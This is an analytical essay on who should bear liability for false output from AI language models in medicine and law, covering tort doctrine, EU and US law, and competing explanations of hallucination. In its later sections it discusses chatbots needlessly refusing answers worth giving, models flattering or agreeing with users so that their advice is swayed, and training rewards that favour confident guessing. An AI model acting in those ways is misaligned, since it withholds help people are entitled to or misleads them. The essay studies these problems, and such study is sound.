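In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on the party who can avoid it most cheaply, now called the least-cost avoider. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model that recommends drug doses. The model makes 100,000 recommendations a year, 100 of them are dangerous, and each dangerous one causes $20,000 of harm on average. Three parties could do something about this:

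- The doctors could spend 20 seconds reading each recommendation critically. At $180 an hour, this costs $100,000 a year.
- The hospital could pay $250,000 for software that compares each recommendation with the patient's current record. It would stop 80 of the 100 errors.
- The developer could improve the model. The hospital's share of the cost would be $300,000, and 90 errors would disappear.

The doctors catch some kinds of error more often than others. They might catch 90 of 100 recommendations for ten times the normal dose of a familiar drug, but only 5 of 100 recommendations based on an outdated laboratory result that their screen does not show. The table adds the cost of each precaution to the harm that remains.

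| Who acts | Total cost, visible errors | Total cost, hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Doctors | $300,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Hospital | $650,000 | $650,000 |
| Developer | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Doctors are the least-cost avoiders of visible errors, meaning that they can prevent the resulting harm at a lower cost than the developer can. Checking a model's output for hidden errors costs doctors as much as it saves, so holding them liable for those errors would hardly make patients safer. The developer should be liable for hidden errors instead. For both kinds of error, having the other party take precautions as well would cost more than it saved.

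If doctors and developers could bargain easily, it would matter less which of them the law held liable. Doctors who faced $1.9 million in damages for hidden errors could pay the developer $300,000 to improve the model. But a single doctor has little power to negotiate with a software company and is more likely to stop using the tool, even if it helps most patients.

Doctors catch fewer errors because of automation bias, which strengthens the argument for placing more of the liability on others. That argument doesn't extend to invented court cases, because a lawyer can look up a citation in minutes. When a patient uses a chatbot alone, only the developer can prevent the error.

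### Professional negligence

Under present law, an injured patient usually sues the doctor or hospital for negligence. The patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. An American judge, Learned Hand, put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

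B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. In the example, the developer's improvement costs $300,000 and prevents $1.8 million of expected harm, so omitting it would be negligent under the formula.

Courts mostly judge doctors by what a competent member of the profession would have done. That standard can change as AI spreads, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that it may come to include the use of AI. A policy brief by the American Medical Association treats liability for using a tool and for not using one as open questions. A doctor could then be sued for following wrong advice or for ignoring correct advice. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence and can also be negligent in choosing or maintaining a tool.

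Clients can sue lawyers for malpractice, but in the United States they normally have to show that they would have won without the mistake. Roberto Mata would have found this difficult, because his original suit may have been filed too late. A lawyer who cites fabricated cases can therefore avoid liability to the client for negligence, even if the court imposes a fine.

### Is a chatbot's answer a product?

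Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer, sometimes without proving ordinary negligence. American law recognizes three kinds of defect: a manufacturing mistake, an unsafe design and an inadequate warning. This law is difficult to apply to chatbots because a product is traditionally defined as a tangible object, and a chatbot supplies words.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat, became critically ill, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. However, it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as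 a product.

A chatbot that recommends a dose resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims over her son's death proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot, but only insofar as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in the conversations. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. A plaintiff who follows this reasoning would base the claim on the missing safeguard that let a false answer through, rather than on the answer.

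If the chatbot is a medical device, other doctrines can protect its maker. In most states, a manufacturer of prescription drugs or devices does not have to warn the patient if it has adequately warned the doctor. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), premarket approval by the FDA also blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. Devices that reached the market through the easier 510(k) route generally do not get this protection.

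### Contracts that shift the risk

Developers use contracts to pass the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI, for example, has told users in its consumer terms to check output for accuracy and has capped its liability at $100 or the amount paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. In contracts between companies, an indemnification clause can require a hospital to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

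Such contracts do not bind the patient, who never signed them, but they can influence who pays. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The tool was not a chatbot, but developers of medical language models can put the same term in their licenses.

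Making the doctor responsible for the tool's errors is efficient only if the doctor can detect them. In the dosing example, a clause that makes the doctor responsible for every decision would remove the developer's reason to spend $300,000 on preventing hidden errors, even though no one else could prevent them as cheaply.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled part of the question with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

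Several provisions help claimants when it is hard to prove what went wrong inside a model. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise from updates under their control, and the developer of a foundation model can be liable as the maker of a defective component. A contract cannot remove the injured person's rights.

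The directive is much more useful to patients than to litigants. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A person who loses a lawsuit because of an invented case therefore gets no compensation under it.

The new directive also leaves open whether a false answer is a defect in software or merely false information. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice does not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer could cite this ruling.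 The injured person could reply that a newspaper carries advice written by someone else, while the software's main function is to generate the answer. Until a court decides, patients cannot be sure that the directive covers false answers, the most typical failure of a medical chatbot.

Member states also have some choice over a defense for manufacturers who could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers may invoke it for errors that no existing test would reveal.

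The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for financial loss from a false legal answer therefore still depend on each country's rules.

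### American suits over false output

The clearest American ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia state court decided in OpenAI's favor in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit, and the summary falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host with no connection to the suit, as accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the statement, and the court held that ChatGPT's warnings would have kept a reasonable reader in his position from taking it as fact. The court also found no negligence and no damages.

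The ruling came from a trial court and concerned defamation, so it does not settle liability when a patient believes a false answer and is injured. But it means a general disclaimer can protect a developer even if it does little for users.

Businesses that use chatbots with customers have had less success in blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* concludes from the case that a company is likely responsible for what its AI tells people on its behalf. By that reasoning, a clinic would be responsible for what the chatbot on its website says, no matter who built the model.

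Eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

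The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains that the outcome may depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. New Mexico used this approach against Meta and won $942 million in penalties and other relief. According to the article, OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has since added safeguards.

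In such a suit, the state does not have to prove that an answer is a product or trace one patient's injury to one false sentence. But a developer could meet a duty to describe its product honestly by advertising it more modestly, without making its answers more accurate. The states have asked courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, and those changes would affect patients more directly.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. The *Garcia* ruling fits his description, but *Walters* and the Alabama case do not. In 2026, a patient injured by a false chatbot answer could not predict the result of a suit against the developer.

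### Physicians, hospitals and industry

The uncertainty has set off a dispute about who should pay. According to Vaidya, health care providers asked the FDA in October 2026 to hold developers responsible, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This applies the least-cost-avoider argument to testing. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) had already argued in a letter to the agency that the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws harder for hospitals to identify, and that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff to monitor such tools.

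The hospitals' position has a weak point, because in the same letter they ask the FDA not to apply monitoring standards to decision support tools that fall outside the definition of a device. If vendors did not have to monitor these tools, hospitals would have less of the information they say they need from vendors.

The AMA proposed a more detailed division of duties that autumn. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the proposal assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and health care organizations. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the proposal targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

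In November the association went further and called for state and federal laws that would do the following, as Bettelheim describes:

- protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended;
- make hospitals, insurers and technology vendors responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product;
- require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

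In one of the association's examples, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician cannot verify the inputs. This closely resembles the hidden errors in the dosing example, and protecting the physician is reasonable here. Making an organization pay when it requires doctors to use a tool also makes sense, because the organization chose the product and the doctors could not refuse it.

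The insurance requirement addresses a separate problem, which is that some companies could not pay for the harm they cause. A start-up with $1 million in assets has little financial reason to prevent $5 million of harm, since bankruptcy limits its loss. An insurer would have to cover the full $5 million and could charge more for tools that fail often.

The protection for physicians is harder to defend when the error is one a doctor could see. A doctor with full immunity would have no financial reason to check for a tenfold overdose. The condition that the doctor used the product as intended could prevent this, because most tools are meant to be used under a doctor's review. But a developer could then write instructions too demanding for any busy doctor to follow, and doctors would lose the protection. If the law did protect the doctor and the device had premarket approval, the patient might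 have nobody to sue.

Industry's published replies concern regulation more than liability. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk, according to Bettelheim. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to consider the presence and qualifications of a human reviewer when it judges how dangerous an output is. That would count the doctor as a safeguard, but the AMA argues that doctors often cannot act as one. Measuring how often doctors catch each kind of error would help settle the disagreement.

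### A duty to reduce careless speech

Lawsuits work poorly for small errors that affect many people, because no one person is harmed enough to sue. Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell addressed this problem in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024). They call output "careless speech" when it is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry mainly that it gradually damages science, education and shared knowledge in a democracy.

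"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" examines European human rights law and EU legislation on AI, online platforms and liability, and finds only limited duties of truthfulness in particular sectors. It therefore proposes a legal duty on providers of language models to reduce careless speech, whether a model serves one field or many. As precedents, it cites the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and a German case in which Google's autocomplete linked a businessman's name to fraud and Scientology. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that Google could be liable if it failed to act after learning of the violation.

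Such a duty is attractive in medicine and law because it would apply before anyone was injured. It would also cover general chatbots whose makers avoid medical claims. The proposal does not specify how much error a provider may tolerate, and it has not become law. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to help determine what models should treat as true, so that companies do not decide this alone.

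### Accuracy in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already imposes a general duty of accuracy for personal data. Whoever controls the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and people can demand the correction of false data about themselves.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has applied these rules to ChatGPT in two complaints. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person. The second, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely claimed was in prison for murdering two of his children. The same output included correct details about his family and home town. Both complaints present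 noyb's view of the law, not a regulator's finding.

In May 2024, a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users about unreliable output helps with transparency but is not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. This view of disclaimers is stricter than the Georgia court's in *Walters*.

Correcting a false statement is technically awkward because a model does not store a fact such as a birthday in a record that someone can edit. The developer can filter the output, retrain the model or have it search for current information before it answers. Filtering hides the false statement from users but may leave its source in the model.

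Data protection law also covers only information about identifiable living people. A false allergy in a patient's AI-written record would be inaccurate personal data, and so would a fake opinion attributed to a real judge. A general statement that gives the wrong maximum dose for a drug would not be personal data, although it could injure far more people.

### Truth, free speech and needless refusals

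A broader duty of accuracy needs a standard for what counts as accurate. Some statements are easy to judge, such as whether a court case exists. Others depend on the source. Masimov and colleagues found that some flagged claims followed another edition of the guideline. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case also disagree in good faith about what a precedent means. A duty limited to checkable facts would avoid most of these disputes but miss much bad advice. Lawmakers could instead require reasonable steps, such as testing, retrieval and correction of reported errors, so that a regulator would not have to judge every answer.

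In the United States, a general ban on false output would probably conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as anyone's speech, and the judge in *Garcia* declined to hold at an early stage of the case that it does. Even if it does not, users may have their own right to receive information. Narrower duties are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge, especially those concerning fraud, false advertising or the design of a dangerous product. European law allows proportionate limits on speech to protect health and other people's rights, so a general ban would be easier to defend there.

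A third objection is that developers would make their chatbots refuse too many questions. Suppose a correct answer is worth B to a patient, a wrong one causes harm H, and the model is right with probability p. Answering benefits patients on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × H

A developer that earns r per answer and must pay for all harm will answer only if

r > (1 − p) × H

With B = $50, H = $500 and r = $1, patients benefit from an answer whenever the model is more than 91% likely to be right. The developer lets the model answer only when that probability is above 99.8%. It would therefore block an answer that is 95% likely to be right, even though that answer would be worth $22.50 to the patient on average. The thresholds differ because the developer pays for the whole harm of a wrong answer but receives only a small part of the benefit of a right one.

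A duty to take reasonable care reduces this distortion, since a developer that meets the standard would not pay damages for the remaining errors. Strict liability is easier to justify for narrow products such as a dosing tool, because the maker can charge a price closer to the product's benefit. For general chatbots, lawmakers could also treat needless refusals as failures, as the FDA is considering in its tests for medical devices. Developers would then have to report how often a model needlessly refuses to answer as well as how often it is wrong.

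## Which remedies reach a cause

A developer that must pay for harm could remove whatever causes the errors, or it could block more answers. Telling these apart requires knowing the causes, and researchers disagree about them. The four main explanations are the design of language models, the way developers train and grade them, the market for chatbots, and the conditions in which people use them.

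### Models that predict text

The first account blames the design:

1. A language model learns which text is probable, and nothing in its design checks whether a statement is true.
2. Retrieval, filters and other safeguards leave that design unchanged.
3. False statements will therefore continue until developers adopt a different design or keep language models out of dangerous uses.

In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination is a limit of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. They say added safeguards can "mask but never resolve" this limit, and they want designs that can withhold an answer.

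The best-known critic of the design is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he said the industry's focus on language models was leading to a "dead end". At a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", which simulate situations instead of predicting text. According to HLTH (2026), the clinical software company Nabla will get first access to them, and Nabla's founder also runs AMI Labs. LeCun and Nabla's founder therefore have a commercial interest in world models, and a large investment is not evidence that these models make fewer medical errors.

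Decision models are a more modest alternative. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that neither next-token prediction nor training on human preferences requires a model's stated probabilities to match how often it is right. The developers of the decision models it examines train them for this match. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a design that can also answer that none of the options applies. A first version trained on real legal documents was promising, but the paper does not establish whether it works in production.

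Design alone does not easily explain ChatGPT's record of fabricating citations. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the share of fabricated citations fell about twentyfold between GPT-3.5 and the best GPT-4o release, though the basic design stayed the same. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* argues similarly, on theoretical grounds, that the right data and algorithm could make errors negligibly rare. It therefore attributes harmful error rates to the data or the algorithm, not to mathematical inevitability. But it does not establish that anyone can obtain such data, so those who blame the design can reply that the solution exists only in theory.

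### Rewards for guessing

The second account is the argument of Kalai and colleagues:

1. After pretraining, a model lacks many facts.
2. Most tests and training rewards give a guess some chance of earning points, but give "I don't know" none.
3. Models therefore guess when they should abstain, and will continue to do so until the scoring changes.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) contrasts this view with the first. If the rewards cause hallucination, it is a "solvable engineering challenge" and developers can keep the transformer.

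In this theory, however, errors first arise in pretraining, and scoring explains only why they persist. A model also can't abstain from its wrong answers unless something distinguishes them from its right ones. TypeSafe trained Jev for calibration, but when Du and colleagues tested it, one version gave some wrong medical decisions a probability of exactly 1, and better scoring would not have supplied the knowledge it lacked.

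### Pressure to please customers

The third account looks at how companies make money:

1. Companies profit when people like a chatbot and keep using it.
2. People tend to like answers that sound certain and agree with them.
3. Companies therefore have a reason to sell products that give such answers, even when the honest answer is doubtful or unwelcome.

The legal scholars Li, Yi and Chen support much of this argument in *Accuracy paradox* (2026). They cite research showing that training on human ratings rewards agreeable answers. They also discuss advertising. In 2025 OpenAI added product recommendations with purchase links to ChatGPT, and one user complained that it had promoted a nutrition program during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer called this a hallucination and said the company did not run ads.

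People who accept this account favor remedies that make errors expensive for the company, such as liability, consumer protection suits and rules on advertising. However, the same market has produced very different models. In *IslamicLegalBench*, two commercial models accepted few of the false assumptions, while GPT-OSS-120B, which is free to download, accepted most of them. This failure therefore neither requires profit from each conversation nor follows inevitably from it. Makers of legal research tools also know that customers will pay for accuracy, although advertising it costs less than achieving it.

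### Overwork and lack of access

The fourth account starts with the user:

1. Every tool makes mistakes, and users with enough time, knowledge and access to sources can catch many of them.
2. Many lawyers lack the time, many litigants lack a legal database, and many patients lack a doctor.
3. Errors therefore do most of their harm where people must rely on answers they cannot check.

Liu and colleagues hold this view of legal errors and criticize sanctions for leaving such conditions in place. They cite cases in New York, Kansas and New Mexico in which lawyers gave lack of time as a reason for not checking AI-generated citations carefully. An opinion piece published by Patient Safety Learning makes a similar point about medicine, where clinicians are overloaded and patients often lack the knowledge to challenge a fluent answer.

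The matching remedies include free case law, legal aid, more clinical staff and easier access to doctors. They would be valuable even if chatbots never made mistakes, but they are expensive and slow. People may still not check a chatbot's output with these remedies in place. The partner in *Johnson v. Dunn* worked at a large firm with a policy on AI, yet he did not look up his citations. Lawyers may also use the time AI saves them to file more documents instead of checking them.

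### Removing one condition at a time

One test can be applied to all four accounts. If the condition were removed and everything else stayed the same, which errors would remain?

| Condition removed | Citation errors that remain | Triage errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Real cases cited for the wrong point | Emergencies rated too low; facts the user leaves out |
| Rewards for guessing | False citations to which the model gives a high probability | Emergencies missed because the threshold for referral is too high |
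| Pressure to please | Most fabrications, because they arise in pretraining | Misjudgments that have nothing to do with reassuring the user |
| Overwork and lack of access | False citations in drafts, some of which nobody looks up | Wrong advice that people trust instead of calling a doctor |

Removing text prediction works best against fabricated citations, because a system that can only choose from a database of real cases cannot invent one. It can still choose badly, as Jev sometimes did in Demir's test. Removing the rewards for guessing would probably prevent many fabrications too, but nobody has measured how many. Better conditions would not change ChatGPT's output, but they would stop more of the errors before they reach a court.

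Wrong triage advice is harder to remove. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomized trial in which people judged how urgent medical cases were before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and did not improve with ChatGPT. But Ada's advantage came from cases that needed only care at home. Neither tool produced a statistically significant improvement for emergencies, and people using Ada still misjudged 18% of emergencies. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found that dedicated triage tools recommended too little care in 2% to 17.2% of cases.

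Chatbots may miss some emergencies because they tend to agree with people. Ramaswamy and colleagues included cases in which family or friends played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a changed recommendation by 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were toward less urgent care. A less agreeable chatbot might be swayed less. However, the test does not show that commercial pressure caused the tendency to agree.

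Another cause fits none of the four accounts. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, reanalyzed the ChatGPT Health cases. A triage decision requires an estimate of how likely an emergency is, and a judgment of how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone to the hospital needlessly. If missing an emergency is r times as bad and the probability of an emergency is p, referral is the better choice when

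p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r)

At r = 1, the patient should go to the emergency department if p is above 50%. The threshold falls to about 17% at r = 5 and about 9% at r = 10. Two models that both estimate a 30% chance of an emergency can therefore give opposite advice if they use different values of r.

Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. The models estimated the risk well, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. Yet ChatGPT Health had missed about half of the emergencies. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers ChatGPT Health, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it referred roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals.

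A one-sentence instruction may thus prevent errors that a new design or scoring rule would leave in place. But some models follow such instructions better than others, and small models without reasoning barely responded. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because the version in the original study was no longer available. That version had caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms, so its unstated priorities do not fully explain the emergencies it missed.

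The removal test also has a weakness, because it treats the conditions as separate. Lamba and colleagues note that causes at different stages can interact, as when flawed training data combines with an unstable way of choosing tokens. If an error needs two conditions, as in *Mata*, removing either one prevents it, so both pass the test.

### The accuracy paradox

All four accounts are based on the assumption that the goal is fewer errors. Li, Yi and Chen question this in work first published as a preprint in 2025. They argue that developers and regulators treat accuracy as the main sign of a trustworthy model, and that pursuing it can hide other harms or make them worse. They call this the accuracy paradox and describe three groups of harm.

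Accuracy usually means agreement with reference answers, but an answer can be false even if each of its parts is accurate. An invented journal article, for example, often combines real authors with a real journal. As a model becomes more accurate, people also trust it more and check it less, so its remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed. Li and colleagues consider even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% a serious problem in law and medicine, because users cannot tell which answers are wrong.

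The second group concerns people's ability to decide for themselves. A chatbot could describe an advertised painkiller accurately without mentioning a cheaper equivalent. A fact-checker would find no error in such output, which Li and colleagues call "not inaccurate". They also warn that single-question tests miss what happens in long conversations, where a model may gradually adapt its answers to the user's opinions.

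The third group affects society. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) is a version of the argument that compares European and American law. It raises the concern that rules on accuracy will push developers toward safe, mainstream answers, so that minority views become harder to find and people get less practice in critical thinking. It cites an experiment with 293 writers in which AI help made stories more fluent but also more alike.

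In their reading, current law misses most of these harms. The EU AI Act bans manipulation only when it is purposeful and causes significant harm, so the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that merely learned to please its users. American proposals mostly treat accuracy as part of a system's "performance".

Li and colleagues do not want less accurate models. They call accuracy "necessary, but insufficient" and propose several additions:

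- Models should express uncertainty, abstain when appropriate and give reasons that users can examine.
- Assessments should look for accurate-seeming answers that could mislead people. They would cover the developer's organization, the model and each application.
- On contested questions, models should present several views and the sources behind them.
- Rules should depend on the use, with strict limits where facts matter and more freedom for creative work.

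### Objections to the paradox

The argument is conceptual, and the journal article states that it used no data. The studies it cites show that people trust fluent or persuasive answers, but they don't show that a more accurate model left its users worse off. Li and colleagues often blame accuracy for effects of fluency, and a developer can improve one without the other. The invented article in their example is also an ordinary accuracy error, which looking up the whole reference would catch.

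The claim about trust is more plausible, and experiments on automation bias support it. But lost vigilance can do only limited damage. If a share e of answers is wrong and users catch a share v of the errors, then uncaught errors make up e × (1 − v) of all answers. With 5% errors and users who catch 60% of them, that is 2% of answers. If a better model makes only 3% errors but users catch just 20% of them, it rises to 2.4%. If the new model's error rate is below 2%, however, fewer errors get through than before even if nobody checks the answers. Overtrust can therefore cancel a modest improvement but not a large one, unless the remaining errors are more dangerous.

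The argument is stronger for selective or commercially slanted answers, because a remedy that only counts false statements will not detect them. Such answers also matter in medicine and law. A tenant who asks about an unsettled rule and hears only the landlord's interpretation has been told nothing false, but may give up a good case.

### The case for treating symptoms

A hospital or law firm that buys a chatbot cannot change the model's design, its training, the developer's business model or the number of doctors and lawyers. It can start looking up every citation immediately. The lookup works even while the causes are disputed, because an invented case is missing from the database whatever led the model to invent it.

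Catching errors can also help to find their causes, since an organization can't diagnose errors it never records. Pesaranghader and Li describe a cycle in which an organization detects errors, works out their likely source and chooses a fix to match. For example, if an answer is wrong because the model's information is out of date, retrieval is a better fix than retraining.

Ackermann and Emanuilov object that safeguards mask the underlying problem. Safeguards also cost money for as long as the problem lasts, and they reduce the pressure on developers to solve it. This is a reason to tell developers about the errors that safeguards catch, but not to let those errors through, because a better design in five years won't help a patient who gets the wrong dose today.

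### What happens when reviewers rely on the checker

Remedies for symptoms can be powerful in combination. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers contain an error, an automatic checker catches 80% of the errors, and a human reviewer catches 60% of those that remain. The share of answers that still contain an error is

5% × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4%

Now suppose that the reviewer relaxes because the checker exists, and catches only 20% of what it misses:

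5% × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8%

| Checks in place | Errors left in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 500 |
| Reviewer alone, catching 60% | 200 |
| Checker alone, catching 80% | 100 |
| Both, with a careful reviewer | 40 |
| Both, with a relaxed reviewer | 80 |

The relaxed reviewer lets through twice as many errors as the careful one, but still far fewer than the 200 that the careful reviewer would miss without the checker. Adding a checker can increase the number of remaining errors only if it catches a smaller share than the reviewer caught alone. If the checker caught 50% of errors and the reviewer relaxed to catching 20% of the rest, 200 would remain, and the organization would have paid for the checker without any benefit.

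The calculation assumes that the errors a checker misses are as easy for a person to catch as the errors it finds. In law they are probably harder. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 caught every nonexistent case but missed some misrepresented sources, which a reviewer can find only by reading the decision. The reviewer could therefore catch a smaller share of errors while working just as hard.

Removing causes and catching symptoms also work together. If a better model halved the error rate to 2.5%, the relaxed reviewer would again leave 40 errors in 10,000 answers, unless the improvement led the reviewer to relax further. An organization can test for this by planting a few known errors among the answers and counting how many the reviewer catches.
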